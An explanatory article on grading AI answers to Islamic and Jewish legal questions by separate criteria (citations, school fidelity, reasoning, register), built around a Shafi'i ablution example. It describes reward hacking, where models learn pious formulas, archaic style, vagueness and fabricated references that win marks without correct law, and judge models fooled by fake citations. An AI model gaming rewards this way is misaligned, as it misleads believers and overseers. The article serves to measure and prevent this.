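# Scoring AI answers on religious law by separate criteria, so that style and hedging are not rewarded

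## What is being rated, and why one overall mark can be gamed

Decomposed scoring is a way to grade AI answers to questions of Islamic, Jewish or other religious law. Instead of one overall mark, an expert gives each answer separate marks for its citations, its fidelity to the asker's legal school, its legal reasoning and its language. Developers use expert marks to compare models and to train them. The marking method matters more in training, because training makes a model produce more of whatever earned high marks, and an expert may give a high overall mark for classical phrasing or a pious closing as well as for correct law.

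*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) observes that many people now turn to language models for religious guidance. Some ask what they must do before the next prayer.

### Fatwas, responsa and schools

In Islam, the traditional answer to a question of religious law is a fatwa, a legal opinion from a qualified jurist called a mufti. Unlike a court judgment, it is normally not binding. The mufti relies on the facts given in the question and does not investigate further. A fatwa can be as short as a yes or no, or as long as a book. Rabbis answer questions of Jewish law in a similar form, the responsum.

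Muftis have usually answered from within a school (in Arabic, *madhhab*), a tradition of religious law with its own methods and accepted rulings. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and which one people follow varies by region. A school's established position is the ruling its recognised authorities treat as standard. A fatwa may depart from that position to suit a person's circumstances, so Atif and colleagues kept fatwas out of FiqhQA, their set of test questions, and used only established positions. They took 120 questions, mostly on worship, from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law and recorded each of the four schools' answers.

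One of their questions concerns the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold that the law prescribes this prayer, while Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that it does not. Both sides know the reports that the Prophet prayed this way for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, but the Hanafis and Malikis treat the episode as a privilege of the Prophet's. The others reply that anyone who claims a privilege must show evidence for it. An answer of "not prescribed" is therefore right for a Hanafi but wrong for a Shafi'i.

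Jewish law has similar cases, in which a rabbi has to know which custom the questioner follows. Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code permits rice at Passover, while Moses Isserles, in his glosses on the code, upholds the Ashkenazi custom of avoiding it.

### A husband, his wife's hand and two answers

Before prayer, a Muslim performs ablution by washing the face, forearms and feet and wiping the head. Certain events invalidate it. If a man who follows the Shafi'i school touches his wife's hand after ablution, must he wash again?

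In his school, touching his wife's skin breaks his ablution. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, in *Al-Kafi #1118*, ruled on almost exactly this case for a Malaysian husband who shakes his wife's hand on his way to work. Both spouses lose their ablution, with or without desire, unless something, however thin, separates their skin. The office quoted al-Nawawi, the thirteenth-century jurist who wrote *al-Majmu'*, one of the school's major reference works. The rule covers any man and woman whom kinship does not bar from marrying, including a husband and wife.

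The other schools rule differently. Parsa, Adak and Aziz (2024) compare their positions in *The effect of women's touch on the violation of ablution*. In the Hanafi school, ordinary touch does not break a man's ablution, whether or not he feels desire. In the Maliki school, it does if he sought or felt pleasure in the touch. Hanbali jurists have transmitted all of these views, and their standard view is close to the Maliki one.

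*Pandangan Mazhab Fiqh dalam Kes Batal Wuduk* (Ab. Ghani, 2008) gives the same Shafi'i position, drawing on Wahbah al-Zuhayli's encyclopedia of comparative Islamic law and older manuals. It also records dissent within the school. Ibn Surayj reportedly held that only touch with desire breaks wudu, and two other Shafi'i jurists that only deliberate touch does. Al-Nawawi dismissed these opinions as anomalous and weak. The established position is therefore not in doubt, but someone who wanted the opposite ruling could still cite a real Shafi'i jurist for it.

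Much of the disagreement is about what "touched" means in Qur'an 5:6. The verse tells believers who find no water to purify themselves with clean earth, and the people it covers include those who have relieved themselves and those who have "touched women". Hanafis take "touched" to mean intercourse, as the Prophet's Companion Ibn Abbas did. According to Parsa and colleagues, they point out that the verse has just dealt with both lesser and greater impurity for people who have water. If "touched" means intercourse, the part about earth covers both as well, but if it means touching by hand, that part merely repeats the lesser kind. Shafi'is answer that the word comes next to relieving oneself, after the verse has finished with greater impurity, so it belongs with the things that require only ablution. Amjad Rasheed, explaining the Shafi'i view, adds other passages in which the same verb plainly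 means touching by hand. Hanafis also rely on a report that the Prophet kissed one of his wives and then prayed without washing again, but Shafi'is reject that report as weak.

Now suppose that a model gives our Shafi'i two different answers. This is Answer A:

> All praise belongs to God, and may His blessings rest upon His Messenger. Know, O questioner, that the jurists, God have mercy on them, have differed in this matter. Their difference rests on the words of the Exalted, "or you have touched women" (Qur'an 5:6). Some hold that any touch of the skin breaks ablution, some that only touch with desire does, and others, following Ibn Abbas, read the verse as a seemly allusion to intercourse. Abu Dawud and al-Nasa'i relate that the Prophet kissed one of his wives and then prayed without renewing his ablution. The weightier view is thus that the touch of a wife's hand does not break ablution,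 and you need not renew it. And God knows best.

This is Answer B:

> Yes, you need to wash again before you pray. In the Shafi'i school, skin contact between husband and wife breaks ablution, with or without desire, because the school reads "touched women" in Qur'an 5:6 to include touch with the hand. If there was cloth between your hands, your ablution is still valid.

The texts in Answer A are real and its survey of opinion is fair. But it gives the Hanafi ruling, and the man has no way of knowing that this is not his own school's. IslamQA's *Wudhu breaking through touching one's wife according to the Shafi'ee mazhab* deals with a Shafi'i in nearly this position, who had touched his wife by mistake, knew the Hanafi view, and prayed without washing to make life easier. The mufti told him that his ablution had broken and that he should renew it. Answer A is a bit thin even as Hanafi advice.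 Faraz Rabbani, answering for that school, notes that its jurists recommend renewing ablution after such a touch, out of respect for the disagreement.

Answer A is wrong because the asker said which school he follows, not because it mentions the Hanafi view. In another answer on IslamQA, a mufti told a man whose wife was angry at his keeping away from her that "our school has no dispensation" here, and that his only option was to follow another school, such as that of Abu Hanifa, the Hanafis' founder, so the man knew what he was choosing. Not all muftis answer by school. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *When a male doctor examines female patients*, described a strict view, a lenient one and a range between them, and preferred a middle view without naming a school.

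Answer A is also full of surface markers, which make an answer look learned without showing that it is: the opening praise, "Know, O questioner", and the closing formula. Two real fatwas show how little these features reveal about whether an answer gets the law right. The Malaysian one opens with praise of God, quotes scripture and a classical authority, ends with "God knows best" in Arabic, and gives the Shafi'i ruling correctly. IslamWeb's *Touched husband accidentally without sexual desire* (2003) opens and closes the same way, goes through all four schools and adopts the Hanafi ruling. But it misstates the Shafi'i position by listing desire on both sides as a condition, which al-Nawawi's text contradicts. (The woman who wrote to IslamWeb had named no school, and the site was open about its preference, so it did not commit the fault of Answer A.) The manuals that jurists wrote for muftis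 recommended closing with words of this kind as good manners, so the formula appears on both sound and unsound fatwas.

### From an expert's mark to a reward

Developers turn expert opinion into training in a few steps. They have the model write several answers to each question. Experts then mark the answers, or look at two and pick the better one. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers commonly fit a second model to predict their choices. In the standard version this second model gives every answer a number *r*, and the probability that an expert prefers answer *x* to answer *y* is

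1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₓ − *r*ᵧ)).

If two answers have equal numbers, the experts are equally likely to choose either one, and a large gap makes the higher-numbered answer almost certain to be chosen. Fitting adjusts the numbers until these probabilities match the choices the experts made. An answer's number then becomes its reward, and training makes many small changes to the model so that high-reward answers become more likely.

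If the experts gave a holistic score, one overall mark for the whole answer, it would not show why they liked the answer. As a simplification, the score can be written as *H* = *aL* + *bS*, where *L* is the legal quality of an answer and *S* is the strength of its surface markers. Even if no expert intends it, *b* may be above zero, in which case training can raise *H* by increasing either *L* or *S*. It is much easier for a model to learn to begin with praise and end with "God knows best", which works on every question, than to learn what four schools hold on thousands of questions.

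Some widely used training methods make this problem worse. They compare a batch of answers to the same question, then push up those that score above the batch's average and push down the rest. Suppose all eight answers in a batch give the same wrong ruling for the same reason. *L* is then equal across the batch and drops out of the comparison, so style alone determines which wrong answers are pushed up. Much the same happens when all eight are right. As a model's legal answers become more consistent, a growing share of what it learns from a single mark is therefore style.

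This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the developers meant it to measure. It doesn't require cunning. Most experimental evidence for it comes from medicine, science and general dialogue, so applying it to religious law is an inference. That inference assumes little more than that *b* is greater than zero, though only measurement can determine how much greater.

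### Why experts may trust the idiom

Phrasing can sway even experts, because someone trained inside a tradition has good reason to respect its idiom. An aspiring mufti normally spent years with recognised scholars, studying Arabic grammar, hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and law, until a teacher certified him to give opinions. Anyone who could write fluent juristic prose, with the right texts in the right places, had very probably done that reading and learned a good deal of law. The prose was informative because it was hard to produce. Lay people had less to go on, and the manuals recognised that they could hardly verify a mufti's learning, so they were advised to trust their sense of his piety.

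A language model can easily produce prose that reads like a jurist's. Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026), in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, conclude that models can reproduce the deductive patterns of juristic writing but cannot judge the strength of evidence or reconcile competing views. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap, but the argument here depends only on a broader point from Mouhoub (2026), in *Islamic Large Language Models*, that a model can write elegant Arabic while inventing citations or confusing the schools of law. Experts who have learned to treat fluent writing as a sign of knowledge in human authors are then misled.

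That account rests on how jurists train, and it probably doesn't explain every bad mark. The rule is elementary, so a Shafi'i scholar would hardly miss the error in Answer A. But he might still give a respectable overall mark, because the form has only one box and he has to weigh the error against the genuine citations and the fair survey. A Hanafi rater might agree with the ruling, and some raters would defend it on principle. Ab. Ghani argues that binding oneself to a single school in every case is unhealthy, and that Shafi'i pilgrims circling the Kaaba should follow the view that touch without desire leaves ablution intact. A rater who agrees with her could give Answer A a high mark while knowing the Shafi'i rule.

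All of these people might write down the same number, and a developer who reads it cannot tell which of them wrote it.

### Scoring by parts

A decomposed rubric is a scoring guide that gives a separate mark for each of several defined qualities, called criteria. With such a rubric, the Shafi'i scholar has to mark the ruling as wrong under its own criterion, where good citations cannot raise the mark. The rater who favours moving between schools has to mark whether the answer correctly states what the school holds, whatever she thinks its followers should do.

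A simpler remedy would be to score only the ruling against an answer key, meaning a reference ruling with its conditions and sources. Atif and colleagues did something close to this. They used a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, to decide whether each answer agreed with the reference ruling and to rate the match from 1 to 3. Answer A would presumably fail that test and Answer B would pass, correctly. But if the judge compared only the rulings, a correct ruling based on an invented hadith would also pass. Mouhoub counts fabricated hadith among the most serious errors in this field, because readers may take the words for the Prophet's own. People who ask for a fatwa also often want the source and the reason.

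Inheritance law shows how answers can be scored by parts. In QIAS 2026, a shared test that Mouhoub describes, systems are scored on separate stages: identifying which relatives inherit and which of them others exclude, assigning the shares, making any adjustments and computing the final division. Models often give a convincing explanation with a legal or arithmetical error in the middle, so Mouhoub judges stage-by-stage scores more informative than the final answer. Inheritance is unusually well suited to this scoring because the shares are exact fractions. It is harder to mark whether an argument about the word "touched" is sound. QIAS also tests finished systems, and a scheme that diagnoses errors well could still make a poor reward for training.

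Scoring by separate criteria takes experts more time for each answer, somebody has to define every criterion, and a model in training can game a criterion as it can game an overall mark. The argument for it is that somebody can look up the answer to a narrow question, such as whether al-Nasa'i really transmits a given report, but can't look up how good a fatwa is overall.

Four criteria cover most of what a religious-law answer has to get right:

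- **Citations:** the sources exist, contain what the answer attributes to them, and bear on the point.
- **Fidelity to the school:** the ruling is the established position of the school that the asker named, with the conditions that belong to it.
- **Legal reasoning:** the reasons given lead to the ruling by steps that the school's jurists would accept.
- **Register:** the level and manner of the language suit the asker, whatever the legal content, and expressions of caution earn nothing merely for being there.

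Answer A does well on the first and fails the second, and a holistic score would blur exactly that.

Before replacing their present ratings, developers need to find out how much those ratings already reward style and hedging. They can then build the criteria one at a time and add safeguards, such as blinded comparisons and written justifications, to keep a rater's general impression from affecting every score. The next step is to combine the scores into one reward, but a careless formula would again let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Finally, developers can train a model on the combined reward and check whether it games the scores less or only games them in a different way.

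## Measuring how far present ratings reward style and hedging

A developer who already holds a few thousand expert marks could begin by searching them for patterns, such as whether answers that end with "God knows best" score higher than answers that don't. This takes little work, but the result is hard to interpret, because the answers with the formula may also be longer or come from a better model. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, warn that such a comparison can show a large effect for a feature that has no influence on the score.

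Matched pairs avoid this problem. A matched pair is two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature, so any consistent gap between their marks comes from that feature. When the feature is stylistic, subtracting one mark from the other cancels legal quality *L* in *H* = *aL* + *bS* and leaves the effect of style. Honorifics may turn out to have no effect on marks and invented references a large one, so a new rubric written without this test could fix the wrong problem.

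### Building and rating the pairs

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take answers whose legal quality a jurist has already checked against an answer key. Include wrong answers as well as right ones, since a marker may help one kind more than the other.
2. Make a second version of each answer by adding or removing one surface marker.
3. Ask a jurist who won't be rating to read the two versions together and confirm that the ruling, its conditions and its reasons are the same. Drop any pair that fails.
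4. Give both versions to the people who produced the present marks, on the same form and with the same instructions. Mix them with other answers, leave a few weeks between the two versions, randomise which comes first, and don't tell the raters which feature is under test.
5. Subtract the plain version's mark from the decorated version's, and report the average difference for each marker with its uncertainty.

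Answer B, the correct Shafi'i answer about touching a wife's hand, could produce these pairs:

| Marker | Edit to Answer B | Fair change in the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Archaic diction | "You need to wash again before you pray" becomes "It is incumbent upon thee to renew thine ablution ere thou prayest" | None |
| Honorifics | "The Shafi'i school" becomes "the school of Imam al-Shafi'i, God have mercy on him" | None |
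| Fabricated reference | A new sentence credits the same ruling to a manual that does not exist | A fall |
| Closing formula | "And God knows best" at the end | None |

The jurist's check in step 3 is needed because a change in wording can change the ruling. Softening "you need to wash again" to "it would be safer to wash again" turns an obligation into a recommendation, which is close to the Hanafi position. General studies have the same problem. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compares hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers. One hedged version explains that Big-O notation, a measure of how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows with its input, is "mainly" about the worst case. The confident version drops "mainly", which makes it a different and arguably less accurate claim.

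An invented reference doesn't change an answer's ruling but makes the answer worse, so raters should mark it lower. Adding a third version with a genuine reference for the same point helps. The difference in marks between the version with a genuine reference and the one with no reference shows how much raters value references. The difference between the genuine and invented versions shows whether raters notice that a reference is invented. Developers should keep the invented versions out of any training data.

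Anyone can paste in a closing formula by hand. Archaic diction means rewriting the whole answer, usually with a language model, and the model will change other things on the way, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. The model first makes the plain answer archaic and then turns the archaic version back into plain English. If *R* is the mark, the estimate for one answer is

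*R*(archaic rewrite) − *R*(plain rewrite of the archaic rewrite),

and the original drops out. Both versions have now been through the model, so the typos are gone from both. The method works if the model's side effects are the same in both directions and if their influence on the mark simply adds to that of the diction. The jurist has to check both rewrites.

Markers also add words, and raters may be responding to the length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses 500 examples for each kind of bias and controls for length in every test except the one for length bias. For a closing formula, the simplest control is a third version of the answer that ends with a neutral sentence of the same length. The length of the whole answer can matter too. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) notes that its measure of preference for a bullet point depends on how much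 text follows the bullet. A pious closing may likewise affect ratings more after two lines than after a page, so the test answers should be about as long as those raters normally see.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that jurists give marks from 1 to 10, and a developer wants to know whether a closing formula raises them. Every figure in this example is invented. In a small pilot, the difference between the two marks varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation *s* of 1.8 points. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true shift *δ* of half a point, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of pairs needed is

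*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *δ*² = 7.84 × 3.24 / 0.25 ≈ 102.

The jurists rate 102 pairs, and the versions with the formula score 0.6 points higher on average. The standard error is 1.8 / √102 ≈ 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.95. The formula very probably raises marks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

To judge whether 0.6 points is a large effect, the developer makes more pairs in which the style stays the same but one version gives the wrong ruling. Suppose the wrong ruling lowers the rating by 2.4 points. A pious closing, which adds 0.6, then offsets a quarter of that loss. If each of the other three markers also added 0.6 points and the effects added up, a wrong answer with all four would score as well as a plain right one. The effects may well overlap, so it is worth rating some answers that have all four markers.

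Testing four markers also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, if the tests are independent. Holding each test to a 1.25% level brings that chance back to about 5% but raises the requirement to 145 pairs per marker. The four tests can share the same plain versions, so the developer needs 725 marks in total, or 1,450 to draw separate conclusions about right and wrong answers.

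The cost of the test depends mostly on how noisy the raters' scores are. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam essay 1, 7 and 8. The first gave minimal credit because the candidate had left out the decisive provision, while the second was satisfied with a correct conclusion and reasoning that supported it. If jurists disagreed that much on a ten-point scale, and a different one marked each version, the developer would need about 900 pairs to detect a difference of half a point. Having the same jurist mark both versions removes much of this noise, because a strict jurist will mark both strictly. The test still needs several jurists, since a hundred pairs marked by only two would mainly reflect their personal preferences.

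Some developers ask raters to choose between two answers instead of marking each one. They can show the plain and decorated versions side by side, allow ties, and use the score that *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) defines as the share of pairs in which raters prefer the decorated version minus the share in which they prefer the plain one. If jurists preferred the decorated version in 45 of 100 pairs and the plain one in 25, with the rest tied, the score would be +0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. But raters can see exactly how the versions differ and may guess the purpose of the test.

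Developers should reread their own instructions before blaming raters for a shift in scores, because raters who reward fatwa-style phrasing may be following those instructions. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic financial and Shari'ah-compliant reasoning, has a ten-point rubric for fatwas that gives up to one point for clear Arabic and up to one for directness and format, which includes phrasing suitable for a fatwa. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), on AI-written Islamic content, also calls for checks on "stylistic propriety" as well as on theology and citations.

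### Do references help when they are irrelevant or false?

The closest evidence on references comes from lay people, researchers and judge models, and covers general and scientific questions. In the randomised trial *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, with links that were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

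People checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. This doesn't prove that checking removes the effect, because people who check may be more suspicious to begin with. But it suggests that raters who have no time to open sources will reward answers merely for having references.

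Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Search Arena*, a collection of about 12,000 votes in which users compared answers from AI search tools. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Like all patterns found in existing votes, these are correlations and don't establish that the citations caused the preference.

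Researchers seem to behave differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers by 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, but rose by 1.8 points with the same increase in the variety of its sources. In a smaller set, annotators with or working towards doctorates also penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. This evidence too is correlational, but it gives reason to doubt that experts like long reference lists, and a jurist who knows the manuals may be more impressed by one exact reference than by six.

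Judge models are easier to fool. Chen and colleagues tested them with fake references in 2024, and *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adopted the method, using book citations, websites and quotations from famous people. In the most recent test, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues gave three judge models 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had fabricated citations and scholarly jargon and the right answer was plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is about chance.

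These were not matched pairs, since the two answers also differed in truth, and a judge might have failed because it lacked the facts. Missing knowledge can explain only a little of the result, though. Yin and colleagues drew another test from the same set of questions, giving the wrong answer a confident tone and the right answer a hesitant one, and the three models chose correctly at least 92% of the time. So the models could usually identify the right answer, and the references misled them. Adding a warning about false authority to the judge's instructions raised the scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. When the models instead reviewed their own verdicts afterwards, they often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still passed the verdict as unbiased.

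### Length, layout and technical language

Length is the best-known bias in ratings of AI answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in two large datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. This preference is modest, and some of it is deserved, because a longer answer may cover more. Soumik separates a preference for length from a preference for completeness. On 50 pairs in which one version was nearly three times as long but no better, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured the longer one (scores of +0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter. When the short version was incomplete, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

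Layout affected the same judges more. Four of the five strongly favoured a version with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose with identical content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. The judge models therefore can't replace the jurists in a matched-pair test, because the results would reflect the models' preferences. In a legal example from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Its scores were close to the examiners' for style and language, but far too high for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic.

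Jargon is the closest thing to archaic diction in these studies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method to make pairs of answers with and without needless technical terms, then compared people's choices with those of reward models, which developers fit to predict human choices. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, usually by scoring the answer with jargon higher. In a sample of the data behind these models, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. If such a slight preference in the data can lead a reward model to favour jargon, developers should not dismiss a shift of a few tenths of a point in jurists' ratings. However, the link between the data and the models' scores is a correlation, and jargon in medicine or computing may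 not work like the language of a fatwa.

### Confidence, hedging and what jurists might prefer

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) is the main early study of tone. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, carefully annotated the errors themselves, and compared their annotations with those of crowd workers. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. But the cautious instructions also tended to make answers shorter, with fewer claims, and raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of their main comparison, but a jurist checking that the pairs matched in content would have rejected many of the remaining answers.

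If confidence impresses raters, hedging should lower ratings, and some evidence suggests it does. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Raters chose texts expressing uncertainty 9% less often than plain ones, but they didn't favour texts expressing certainty. The reward model favoured plain statements more strongly. On short answers about capital cities, it gave them an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for confident statements and −1.86 for uncertain ones. Zhou and colleagues worked only in English and point out that hedging varies between cultures.

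*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes nearer to a matched-pair test by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers of known correctness. Even with a reference answer for comparison, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain form but only 73.7% with the hedge. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the same set with the hedge. Human raters, who also had the reference answer, were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The human test used only 100 answers, so it could have missed a shift of a few points, but it would have detected one as large as GPT-4o's.

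No published study appears to have measured whether jurists prefer hedged answers, but there are reasons to expect that they might. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the scholars who tested AI systems on questions in their own fields preferred an admission of limits to an unreliable answer. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that religious authorities in several countries hold that rulings must stay with qualified human scholars, and a jurist who agrees may well give a better mark to an answer that refers the asker to one. Present evaluations sometimes include this preference in their criteria. For example, *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) compares six AI systems on four qualities, including how they handle uncertainty. This evidence doesn't show that jurists reward empty caution, only that a developer can't infer the direction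 of the effect from studies of trivia questions.

A test of hedging has to keep apart several things that look alike:

- A formulaic hedge changes nothing in the ruling, as with "God knows best" or "ask a scholar you trust".
- A legal qualification states a condition or exception that changes the ruling in some cases, such as the cloth between the couple's hands in Answer B. Removing it changes the law, so it can't be the variable in a matched pair.
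- An expression of doubt, such as "your ablution may perhaps be broken", is a fault where the school's position is settled and honest where its authorities disagree. Raters who mark it down in the first case are doing their job.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and judge models favoured vague answers far more than people did. Other studies show that such models give lower scores to answers that openly express doubt. A model in training might therefore learn to be vague without sounding unsure.

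The developer should test the effect of adding the formulaic hedge separately for right and wrong answers. A jurist might find "ask a scholar you trust" superfluous after a correct ruling but welcome it after a wrong one, and an average over both would hide the difference. It would also help to have some jurists mark with the answer key and others without it. If the hedge changes marks only when the key is missing, handing out the key may be an easier fix than writing a new rubric.

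## Scoring citations

Scoring citations has to require raters to open the sources. Asking an expert whether the citations are "good" doesn't require this. Hou and colleagues observe that instructions to raters often don't state the standard, even though experts also take shortcuts with citations. They recommend a clear rubric and tools that display the cited passage.

### Five checks in order

A citation here means one source attached to one claim. If an answer uses the same hadith for two claims, that counts as two citations, because the hadith may support only one of them. The rater applies five checks to each citation, stops at the first failure and records which check failed.

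| Check | What the rater asks | Who can do it | A failure on the ablution question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a book, verse or report? | Script or librarian | A Shafi'i manual that nobody wrote |
| Wording | Does the quotation match the text, or the paraphrase keep its sense? | Script for quotations, a trained reader for paraphrases | Quoting Qur'an 5:6 as "touched women with desire" |
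| Attribution | Does it come from the place and person that the answer names? | Script or librarian | Giving the verse as 6:5 |
| Support | Does the passage bear out the claim on some recognised reading? | Jurist | Citing Qur'an 5:6 for the exception about cloth |
| Authority | Do jurists of the named school rely on this source for this point? | Jurist of that school | Telling a Shafi'i to rely on the report of the kiss |

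The cheap checks come first, so that no jurist spends time weighing a passage that doesn't exist.

Support is harder to judge in religious law than in medicine. *MedCite* (2025), which covers citations in medical answers, tells raters to call a statement fully supported only if the source directly addresses all its key terms. By that standard Qur'an 5:6 would support hardly any ruling on touch, since it mentions neither spouses nor desire. Any ruling drawn from the verse depends on how a school reads "touched". The support check therefore accepts any recognised reading, and the authority check tests whether that reading belongs to the asker's school.

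A source can pass the first four checks and still fail on authority. Joseph Karo's code permits rice at Passover, but an Ashkenazi Jew who follows Isserles can't rely on that ruling. Hadith citations also need this check. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of models' Islamic knowledge, has one set of questions on which of the six canonical Sunni collections contains a report and another on how reliable the report is. The report of the kiss appears in Abu Dawud's and al-Nasa'i's collections, both among the six, yet Shafi'is reject it as weak.

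### What a script can settle

An invented verse can read quite naturally, as IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* points out, so it is easy to miss by eye. A script can compare it with the actual text. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) put 251 questions to six small language models, asked them to cite the Qur'an and hadith, and had specialists mark every quotation. ALLaM, an Arabic model, quoted 84% of its verses and 59% of its hadiths correctly, compared with 5% and under 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even a wrong vowel mark counted as an error, and today's leading models are far stronger than any of the six.

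Teams then competed to catch and repair the errors automatically. The best system at catching them told correct quotations from incorrect ones 89.8% of the time, compared with 70% for calling every quotation correct. The best system at repthe repair task restored the right text, or recognised that there was none, in 68.2% of cases, barely above the 67.5% it would have scored by declaring every error beyond repair. A developer can therefore use a script to flag false quotations but shouldn't let it rewrite the answer. Scripts also did better on verses than on hadiths, which fill far larger collections and vary more in wording.

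An accuracy of 90% leaves many mistakes in a set of several thousand citations. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, reduce them with a checker that compares seven model outputs for each quotation and gives no verdict when they disagree too much. On the contest's development data for repair, it set aside 44% of the quotations and reached 94% accuracy on the rest. A librarian could check the ones set aside, which is a lot of work but less than checking every quotation by hand.

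A failed search also doesn't prove that a citation is false. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues note that many classical Islamic texts exist only as scans or unstructured PDFs. When a script can't find a passage from a Shafi'i manual, it should return "not found" and pass the citation to someone who can check the book.

The specialists in the 2025 contest marked only the wording of quotations. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) announced a second contest, which splits a citation into the verse, the hadith's text, its chain of narrators and its claimed source. It separately tests whether the citation is relevant to the question. This comes close to the first four checks, but a relevant passage may still not support the claim. The contest has no task on authority within a school.

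Jurists may disagree about support too. In another part of the 2025 contest, groups of three specialists judged whether a passage answered a question, using four grades from direct answer to irrelevant. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.283 for the Qur'an and 0.235 for hadith. Having four grades makes agreement harder, but a developer should still want at least two jurists on the support check, with a third to settle ties.

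### Invented authorities and what judge models miss

Models also invent legal authorities, and the most detailed recent figures come from American case law. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without a search tool on about 24,000 tasks built from 1,000 US court opinions. When the models were asked which cases a court had cited on a point, the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100.

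For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific authority instead of answering that they didn't know. This figure covers only the low-scoring answers, and some of the authorities may have been real cases that the court hadn't cited, so it isn't a rate of invention. Telling models not to guess reduced the share from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 98.3% for Mistral 7B, and neither model got better at naming the right cases. Newer models with a search tool would presumably do much better. But if a developer's reward gives credit for the presence of a reference, training will encourage models to name an authority whether or not it is the right one.

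Chen and colleagues conclude that checking a citation is easier for models than producing one. If so, a judge model could fill in much of the sheet, but the models' scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In one task, the models had to find and correct errors in citations, such as a wrong volume number. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, while a model that always reported an error but never corrected it would score 40. In another task, the models judged whether a case was the right authority for a principle, and they scored between 67 and 96. But the sample question for that task names the right case before asking about the wrong one, so a model could do well by comparing names.

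Hou and colleagues give another reason for caution. They altered the reference lists of scientific answers and showed them to four judge models that couldn't open the sources. All four gave lower scores for wrong dates, but the drop was larger for an ordinary wrong year than for a future one. Swapping the web links between references, which breaks them, lowered scores by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The changes affected the scores, but it is unclear whether the judges were responding to validity. A judge model that scores citations should be given the source text, as the jurist is.

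### Two shares, and why a count earns nothing

Two figures summarise the sheet:

*P* = citations that pass / all citations attached to legal claims

*S* = legal claims with a passing source / legal claims that need a source

Researchers call these citation precision and citation recall, and use them together. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives the example of an answer that cites every page on the Internet for every statement. Such an answer would have high recall but very low precision.

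Sometimes two sources support a claim only together. The same study counts a partly supporting citation if the claim's sources together support the whole claim and no single source does. This suits legal answers well, since one passage may give a rule and another its exception.

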